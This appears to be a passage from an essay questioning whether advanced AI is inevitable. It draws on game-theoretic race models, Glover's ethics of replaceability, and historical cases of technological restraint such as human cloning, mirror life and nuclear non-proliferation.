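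Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position share their evidence, defer to a vote, or demand more of a project before going ahead. An actor who can't consult the others should ask what it would think if it knew they had all decided against the project. In another of their examples, each of four actors should act only if it estimates the value at more than 1, whereas a lone decision-maker would need only a positive estimate. An AI developer that finds itself the only one willing to build therefore has evidence that it has underestimated the risk.

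The curse also affects treaties. When an agreement needs everyone's signature, the most sceptical party can block it, just as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. A worldwide ban on superintelligence could fail because the state most confident that building it is safe goes ahead, or because the state that sees the least value in a ban refuses to sign.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. A critic took up this concession in a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage, and that past societies were often too deferential, so a bias towards action partly corrected for this. Their defence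 is stronger for irreversible mistakes. A bad book does limited harm, but Australia still has the descendants of the dozen or two rabbits that Thomas Austin released there in 1859.

### Cutting corners to win

So far, each actor has chosen only whether to build. In practice a developer also decides how careful to be, and competition affects that choice even if somebody is sure to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

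Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ / en

so the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/en, or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. A high μ makes it safer, because a team that drops its precautions then gains little compared with the differences in capability.

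Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Teams know only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
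| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams not to know any team's capability, including their own. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and one that doesn't know has less reason to. Knowing only one's own capability is usually safer than knowing everyone's, but it can be more dangerous when enmity and μ are both low. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

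The model assumes that some team will build the AI, as the inevitability argument claims, yet the chance of disaster in the table ranges from 0% to 67%. If five bitter rivals don't know any team's capability, including their own, and one of them drops out, the chance falls from 60% to 50%. This is a problem for a company that says its presence in the race makes no difference. The company can answer that it is more careful than the others, which the model can't assess because all its teams have the same motives. But the company would have to be careful enough to make up for the pressure it puts on everyone else.

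Verification works by showing rivals that the others aren't racing, which removes the reason to race. The finding that information makes racers cut corners is about a different fact, how close a rival is to winning. Inspectors would ideally reveal whether a rival is racing without revealing how close it is. Armstrong and colleagues note a related difficulty, that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

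### How belief in a race can start one

In the assurance game, a state's belief about its rival can decide the outcome even when the belief is wrong. Suppose both states put p at 20%, and each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will hold back. If losing is worth 0, each will hold back if it puts that chance at 31% or more, so both do. Then a politician in one country falsely declares that the race is on. The other country lowers its estimate to 25% and starts building. A year later the claim is true, and the first country's intelligence service correctly reports that its rival is building.

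*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, assesses the risks of describing AI as a race as well as those of an actual race, such as less attention to safety and a greater chance of conflict. Fisher and Severini similarly conclude from the history of predictions that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. Vernor Vinge had already made competition part of his case in 1993, when he argued that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would stop at nothing to be first, which gives any rival who reads him a reason to start early.

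The atomic bomb is the usual historical example. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say that this triggered the British project, although historians usually give more credit to a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists who also feared a German bomb.

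Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. The Americans, who were then starting the Manhattan Project, did not know this. Rotblat joined the project but left late in 1944, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Hardly anyone followed him. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with the help of secrets from the Manhattan Project.

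The original fear was understandable. Losing to Hitler would have been about as bad as anything the scientists could imagine, which puts them in the last column of the trust table, and they had no way of inspecting German laboratories. Fear of a German bomb persuaded people to start the project, but they continued after that fear had gone because by then they had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan. Advocates of a national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project (a US congressional commission recommended one in 2024) would need to explain what would end it if the rival turned out not to be racing.

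### The excuse that it will happen anyway

"Someone else will do it" is often also an excuse. An engineer, a company or a government can offer it without claiming that the result will be good. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in a Polish journal in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, truthfully, that another candidate will take the job if he refuses. Glover observes that a hired killer could usually give the same excuse.

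Glover nevertheless takes the excuse seriously, because he thinks the consequences of acts are what matter. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course from Pomona College, he holds that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he replies to the scientist that such acts are much rarer than people suppose.

People often confuse a tiny difference with none. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. Troubled by conscience, they return a week later and each take a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it. An election is different, because a vote that doesn't change the winner has no effect on the result. The effect of work on AI is mostly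 a matter of degree, as with the beans. If a thousand engineers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, the average engineer's share is nearly nine hours, and it affects everyone on Earth.

The scientist's decision also has side effects. If he refuses, he can do useful work that the person who replaces him might not have done. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job in order to do it slowly and badly, and warns that years of pretence may damage the scientist's honesty in the rest of his life. People who join an AI company to make it safer needn't deceive anyone, but they too lend the work some respectability.

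Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell as well. Withdrawals from a race could work the same way, since each one makes the next actor a little more confident that restraint is possible. But nobody can say in advance how many withdrawals it takes to start a spiral, and a single resignation may not start one.

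Glover is equally critical of the easy replies to the excuse. One is to ask what would happen if everyone acted this way. He answers that if a state in a balance of terror ignored how others would react, it might conclude that it should disarm, and its rivals might then destroy it. Another is to refuse to do wrong oneself, whatever happens, a principle he takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this principle, but thinks they may be protecting their own virtue at other people's expense. He also admits that side effects won't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. Anyone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results will find this too lenient.

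On Glover's account, then, being replaceable removes a person's responsibility only if the replacement would do the same work as soon and as carefully, and if refusing would neither free the person for something better nor influence anyone else. A junior engineer at a large AI company may come close to meeting these conditions. The head of a leading company does not, because few others could replace the company quickly and its rivals adjust their plans to what it does. A government with a large share of the world's AI chips is even further from meeting them. It can offer its rivals an agreement, so whether someone else builds the system depends partly on what that government does.

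## Civil technologies held back, and how to count such cases

Game theory can explain why rivals might hold back, but we need historical evidence to know whether people ever have. Many technologies are absent for ordinary reasons, so a missing technology counts against the inevitability premise only if people could have made it, somebody with the means wanted it, and they held back for a reason other than cost or technical failure.

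Even a case that qualifies may be weak evidence that a technology can be prevented, because people may have kept developing the technology without using it, or may only have delayed something that a later generation will build.

### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has compiled a list of possible cases. In comments on an online forum, he put the number at about 160 and said that many needed much more investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on the legal website Verfassungsblog, gives six reasons for past delays. Sometimes nobody noticed an easy improvement, as with the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733 after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. Sometimes inventors misread the law, as in England, where they neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned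 them. The other reasons are local taste, government policy, bureaucratic infighting, and earlier technical choices that drew money and talent elsewhere. Maas also lists technologies that governments considered and then dropped, including nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, a 10-gigaton bomb and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states began or contemplated.

Many of these cases fail the test. Weavers had not decided against the flying shuttle, since they had never thought of it, and Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft partly to cost. Project West Ford, which he says the United States abandoned, put half a billion copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, and communications satellites soon made more needles unnecessary. Maas acknowledges that officials in some cases thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant,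 and that they seemed in only "a few cases" to act from genuine concern about risks, treaties, their country's standing or public pressure.

A few lasting cases of restraint would refute the claim that every feasible technology gets made. To estimate how often restraint works, a government would also have to count the attempts that failed.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for actors who could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of "concerns about downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor". A state that gives up a weapon for fear of destroying its own cities would not qualify. The definition therefore excludes the restraint that the assurance game describes, in which each player fears for itself, and keeps restraint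 that is harder to explain by self-interest.

The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases. The table gives the estimates from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. (In a vaccine challenge trial, doctors vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which shows sooner whether the vaccine works.)

| Technology | Who could have pursued it | Value forgone | What stood in the way |
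|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | International bodies, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards were slow to approve trials |

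These sums are much larger than what any single actor stood to gain. For geoengineering, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year on net, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation is this uncertainty about who could have captured the value.

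The vaccine estimate has further problems. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) assumes that challenge trials would have brought the COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months, which would have saved about 100,000 American lives by one method and 20,000 by another. Both methods assume that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, although AI Impacts says that preparation takes at least eight months. Researchers who started in January would have been ready in September and had results in November, the same month as the ordinary trials. Researchers have not given up challenge trials altogether, either. Ethics boards have approved dozens of them, and researchers eventually ran one for COVID-19, after regulators had already approved several vaccines.

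An ethics board takes the blame if it approves a study that harms volunteers, but gets little credit if the study saves thousands of lives, so it doesn't share companies' incentive to proceed. In the United States nobody can appeal against its decision, and companies that stood to earn billions could not go ahead without its approval.

Nuclear power shows that limits on use can also slow development. Korzekwa says that each doubling of nuclear capacity at first reduced the cost of new plants by a constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. Around 1970 costs began to rise, steeply in the United States and more gently in France. Regulation and public opposition made plants more expensive to build. Companies built fewer of them, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. This effect depends on learning from use, so it would be weaker for a technology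 that a developer can improve in its own laboratory.

### Mistakes in both directions

A list of held-back technologies can miss cases. Maas points out that new weapons and failed treaties are memorable, while a design that nobody built tends to end up as an obscure footnote, if anyone recorded it at all. Historians may also misread the surviving records and assume that a technology a government rejected because of its risks would never have worked.

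A list of technologies held back can also be too long, because it is easy to mistake a project that would have failed anyway for a case of restraint. Officials who cancel a failing project have some reason to encourage this mistake, since they would rather seem prudent than unsuccessful. Careful research can remove the false cases, but it can't find real cases that left no trace. Two of Maas's examples show what that research involves.

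He includes early electric cars because, in his account, American buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942 to investigate how petrol cars came to dominate within a decade of 1900, when petrol, electric and steam cars were equal contenders. In *Scientific American*, they report that electric cars cost more, but not in relation to their performance, and could travel about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s. This counts against the objection that batteries were too weak to compete until recently. They instead blame the lack of access to electricity. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, discusses their estimate that electric cars might have taken 68–79% of the market if the grid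 had developed twenty years earlier.

That estimate is counterfactual, so it deserves some caution, but the study weakens both the story about masculinity and the objection about batteries. The electric car still isn't a case of restraint, because manufacturers built and sold electric cars and nobody decided that society should do without them. The case is better evidence against the view of Barnett and colleagues that efficiency alone determines which technologies societies adopt.

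Maas's other example is a supposed 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867. The story comes largely from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) shows that Japanese historians have rejected this story since the 1980s for lack of evidence. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the local warriors had 200. Many villagers used their guns to hunt and to kill animals that ate the crops.

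The shoguns restricted gunmakers, and production fell. But Japan was at peace for most of the period, so its rulers also had less need of guns. The case was closer to controlled use and weak demand than to Perrin's description of a society giving up a weapon.

### Human cloning

Human reproductive cloning is a stronger case, though an easy one. In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 such eggs. Many governments responded by banning the cloning of people. Britain passed its ban in 2001, and the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States has never passed a federal ban.

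A few people tried to clone a human anyway, or said that they had. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Research on the underlying science continued. An American team obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.

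Governments and doctors held back human cloning mainly at the stage of use, by refusing to allow or start pregnancies with cloned embryos. This also blocks the last stage of development, because nobody can learn to clone people reliably without trying. The reasons were partly ethical and partly medical, since early attempts would probably have caused many miscarriages and sick infants. The restraint has lasted for a generation, but few people badly wanted the technology. Infertile couples had other ways to have children, and no country expected to gain power from cloning its citizens.

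### Heritable genome editing

Editing the genes of an embryo changes every cell of the person it becomes, who can pass the changes on. More people want this than want cloning, because it could prevent inherited diseases. It is feasible, although nobody has shown it to be safe. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Scientists around the world condemned him, and he spent three years in prison.

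His defection did not start a race to produce more edited babies, but companies have since begun work on the steps that come before a pregnancy. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American start-ups that aim to develop embryo editing: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a conflict between founders, and Tie then started Origin Genomics. Origin Genomics says in its launch statement that it does only research, supervised by an independent ethics board.

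NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports from Origin's laboratory in New York, where scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test which gene editors might safely correct inherited defects. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States. Preventive, a company whose backers include Sam Altman, has raised $30 million, according to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article based on British and American press reports. The company has reportedly considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, though its founder says it has no current plans to start pregnancies and will publish its results before considering clinical trials.

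So the law has restrained use, while development continues in the open. This restraint is fragile because much of the case against edited babies has rested on safety, and the companies are trying to remove that objection. If they succeed, governments will have to decide whether the ethical objections are enough on their own. Demand may be smaller than the companies hope, because most couples at risk can already test embryos during fertility treatment and choose an unaffected one. So far, the delay has lasted eight years since He's announcement, with one known breach.

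### Solar geoengineering

Opponents have held back both the development and use of solar geoengineering. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, which many countries could afford, but no country has tried it.

Scientists were the first to hold back from solar geoengineering. Until 2006 a taboo discouraged them from publishing on it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, published an article calling for research, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. The taboo on outdoor experiments lasted longer. According to IIASA, a research institute in Austria, organisers cancelled a British test after an alliance of campaign groups opposed it, and a Swedish one after objections from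 the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe. Both tests would have had negligible physical effects. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) recounts how a Californian city council stopped a third experiment, which sprayed a mist of sea salt to reflect sunlight.

Some opponents feared that experiments would lead to billionaires or single countries using the technology without anyone else's consent. Others feared that geoengineering would distract governments from cutting emissions. Supporters of research replied that ignorance was also dangerous. In Northeastern University's *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the climate scientist Ken Caldeira says the world may one day need geoengineering urgently.

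Whether geoengineering passes the test depends on whether it would work. AI Impacts is confident that its risks are much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, but scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) are not. They say that the few existing models disagree widely, with estimates of the cooling from ten years of the same spraying ranging from less than 1°C to as much as 3°C, and conclude that "we are essentially flying blind". If they are right, governments may be holding back because they don't know what the technology would do. But they don't know partly because research has been held back. Korzekwa notes that opponents call experiments unsafe for lack of evidence, and that the evidence is missing because they have blocked even small experiments. The scientists in CleanTechnica answer that small experiments could not settle the important questions. A government that wanted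 proof before using geoengineering might therefore never get it.

The restraint is already weakening. In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets carried out a small unauthorised release in Mexico. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* says that research is still mainly modelling but is growing to include small outdoor experiments, and that public experiments meet strong resistance. Opponents have clearly delayed the technology, but it is too early to call this lasting restraint, because most of the damage that would make countries want geoengineering has not happened yet.

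### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and mostly uses right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism made of molecules with the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, but biologists have made mirror-image molecules for decades, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which makes them promising as drugs.

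In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists (CNRS Le journal, *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, and several had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and its natural predators might fail to attack it. A mirror bacterium would find less food than an ordinary one, but the group concluded that a robust one might still spread through the environment and cause deadly infections.

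Few scientists now defend creating mirror life. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that nearly everyone agrees it would be a mistake. Ireland adds that preventing it is harder than one might expect. The research that leads to useful mirror molecules also produces components of a mirror cell. The proposals reported in The Straits Times would therefore allow mirror molecules but limit work aimed at whole organisms. They would also have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

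This is prevention in the strict sense, and the think tank RAND has argued that nothing else would be adequate. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises its reasoning that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so even one scientist acting as He Jiankui did would be too many. RAND expects that some people may try anyway, because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risk, or want a weapon. It advises the United States to work with China from the start, since an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid.

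Mirror life doesn't yet count as a technology that people could have built but chose not to. The 2024 group thought it was at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The incentive to build it is also unusually weak, because mirror molecules offer much of the medical benefit without a living organism, and anyone who released a mirror bacterium would be exposed to it too. So far, scientists have turned against a goal that some of them held, before they had devoted careers and large sums of money to it.

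## Weapons that states have limited or given up

Few people badly wanted cloned babies or mirror bacteria, so they were easy to do without. Weapons are a harder test of restraint, because a state that gives one up may lose a war to a state that doesn't. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as proof that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it has no substitute. Whether the nuclear record supports them depends on whether the aim was to keep every state from building a bomb or only to stop a tenth state from building one.

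### Trying to stop the first bombs

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing their work on uranium fission, so that Germany could not use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. American physicists did withhold their results from 1940, but in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the leading physicists were no longer publishing in the journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

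Governments first tried to prevent national bomb programmes in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. A board of American consultants, following Oppenheimer's lead, proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the plants and materials needed for bombs and develop atomic energy for peaceful uses. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board relied on ownership more than on inspection. If no country had its own enrichment plant, inspectors would not have to guess what a country meant to do with one.

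Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added automatic punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on making, owning or using nuclear weapons, with enforcement measures to follow only after it took effect. The Soviet Union refused to discuss controls until the bombs were illegal, but the United States would not surrender its bombs without working controls. On 31 December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

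A better offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory it continued in secret during the talks. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection that November, but he may have done so to make the Soviet position look reasonable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't either.

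The plan's failure is good evidence that prevention is very hard once one rival has a weapon and the other has started building it. It is weaker evidence about an agreement made before anyone has the weapon, because no government proposed such an agreement before 1945.

### Kennedy's forecast and what happened

By 1963 four states had tested nuclear weapons. At a press conference on 21 March, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He said a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb.

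In 1975, at most seven states had nuclear weapons. China had tested a bomb in 1964, India had exploded a device in 1974, and Israel probably had weapons. Today nine states have them, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The nine are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

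The gap between Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear states and the actual nine doesn't measure what policy achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, which would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound bad. He also qualified his forecast with "unless we are successful", and he partly succeeded that August, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground.

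*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched a programme (one published summary of the paper gives sixteen), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, built a small arsenal in the 1980s and then dismantled it.

Of the 31 states, 14 stopped before they had a programme, and seven more started one but never got a usable weapon. The first group may include governments that merely asked some scientists for a report, so it is weak evidence of restraint. Ten of the 17 states that launched a programme (59%) succeeded. Most of the states that stopped did so early, before the government had spent much money or built an organisation with an interest in continuing.

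The bomb also spread more slowly after the first two decades. Going by the test dates listed in Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, five states got the bomb from 1945 to 1964. In the 62 years since, five more have done so, including South Africa, and none has since North Korea's first test in 2006. Over the same period the bomb became much easier to build, as computers improved and knowledge of the physics spread. If technical ease had been decisive, the yearly chance of another state getting the bomb should have risen, but it fell.

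The spread of nuclear weapons may have slowed partly because the most determined states built them first, and the remaining states wanted them less. This does not explain why Taiwan and South Korea, which wanted nuclear weapons in the 1970s, stopped pursuing them under American pressure.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

The main agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

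The treaty therefore combines prevention with controlled use. It prohibits most of its members from making a weapon but allows them to own most of the technology needed to make one, including enrichment plants. The American board of 1946 had wanted to remove such plants from national control.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the agency was founded in 1957 and grew out of a speech that President Eisenhower gave in 1953. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the government's records, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits. A first bomb made from highly enriched uranium would need roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.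 The agency aims to detect a loss of that size soon enough for other governments to respond.

Inspections that check a state's declared nuclear material work poorly against a government that hides part of its programme. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s beside facilities that inspectors visited regularly, and the IAEA learned how large it was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced an optional additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take dust and soil samples.

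The early treaty was weak in other ways. An account on the history website Bunk compares it to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China did not join until 1992, and six other states with active programmes also stayed out at first. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined in the 1990s, after ending their programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons.

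North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. Diplomats then obtained a freeze on its plutonium production, which lasted from 1994 to 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection worked, exposing the cheating fourteen years before the test, but other governments didn't agree on anything strong enough to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

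### Iran at the end of 2026

The most serious dispute under the treaty is now over Iran. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% needed for a bomb. By the agency's measure, that is enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Since the attack, nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the uranium is.

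Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have seen none of the other facilities. The same month, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Церковный (2026) reported in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* that by 23 November members of Iran's parliament had introduced bills to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member can legally leave the treaty with three months' notice.

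Iran still has no known bomb, more than twenty years after inspectors exposed its secret facilities, so inspections, sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy have together delayed one considerably. Military attacks have probably added to the delay by destroying equipment. But they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium, and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a deterrent. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had a similar effect, turning a hesitant Iraqi effort into a determined and secret one.

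### Why states stopped

States gave up their pursuit of nuclear weapons for different reasons. South Korea depended on American troops, and in the mid-1970s the United States threatened the alliance to make it cancel an order for a French plant that could have extracted plutonium. Taiwan gave in to similar pressure twice, the second time in 1988 after one of its nuclear engineers told the CIA about its program. Sweden had no such protector and seriously studied building a bomb in the 1950s, but dropped the idea in the 1960s because it would have taken money from conventional forces and because much of the public and the governing party opposed it. Argentina and Brazil no longer had reason to fear each other once their military rulers left office, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect both countries' nuclear facilities.

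Political scientists disagree about which of these reasons matters most. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), Scott Sagan distinguished three explanations: threats from abroad, the interests of groups at home, and norms about what a respectable modern state does. He argued that different countries needed different explanations. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Monteiro and Debs gave the most weight to security. They classified states by the severity of the threat each faced, its strength relative to its enemies, and how well an ally protected it. In their theory, a state builds the bomb only if it has both a motive and an opportunity. An ally that covers all of a state's security needs removes the motive. A weak state without allies may have a strong motive but lack the opportunity, because its enemies can attack before the bomb is ready.

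Other scholars look at how outside states made the bomb harder to get. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) treats the spread of nuclear weapons as the result of a market with suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", who try to stop the sales. The United States and the Soviet Union both acted as thwarters despite their rivalry. India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, led the main exporters to agree on common rules. Gheorghe warns that the conditions for this cooperation may be eroding.

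In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller explains why civilian nuclear programmes seldom led to weapons. A country with reactors attracts attention, so other governments are more likely to detect a weapons project there. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because it needs foreign fuel and equipment. Governments deliberately created much of this exposure to detection and sanctions because they feared from the beginning that reactors would lead to bombs. Miller therefore suggests that the fear was partly a "self-defeating prophecy". A belief that a technology will spread can thus help to stop it if people respond by trying to prevent the spread, which the inevitability argument discourages.

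Nobody can cleanly separate these explanations, because there are only 31 cases and most had several causes. The United States, for example, guaranteed South Korea's security but also threatened to end that guarantee, and the threat worked only because South Korea valued the guarantee.

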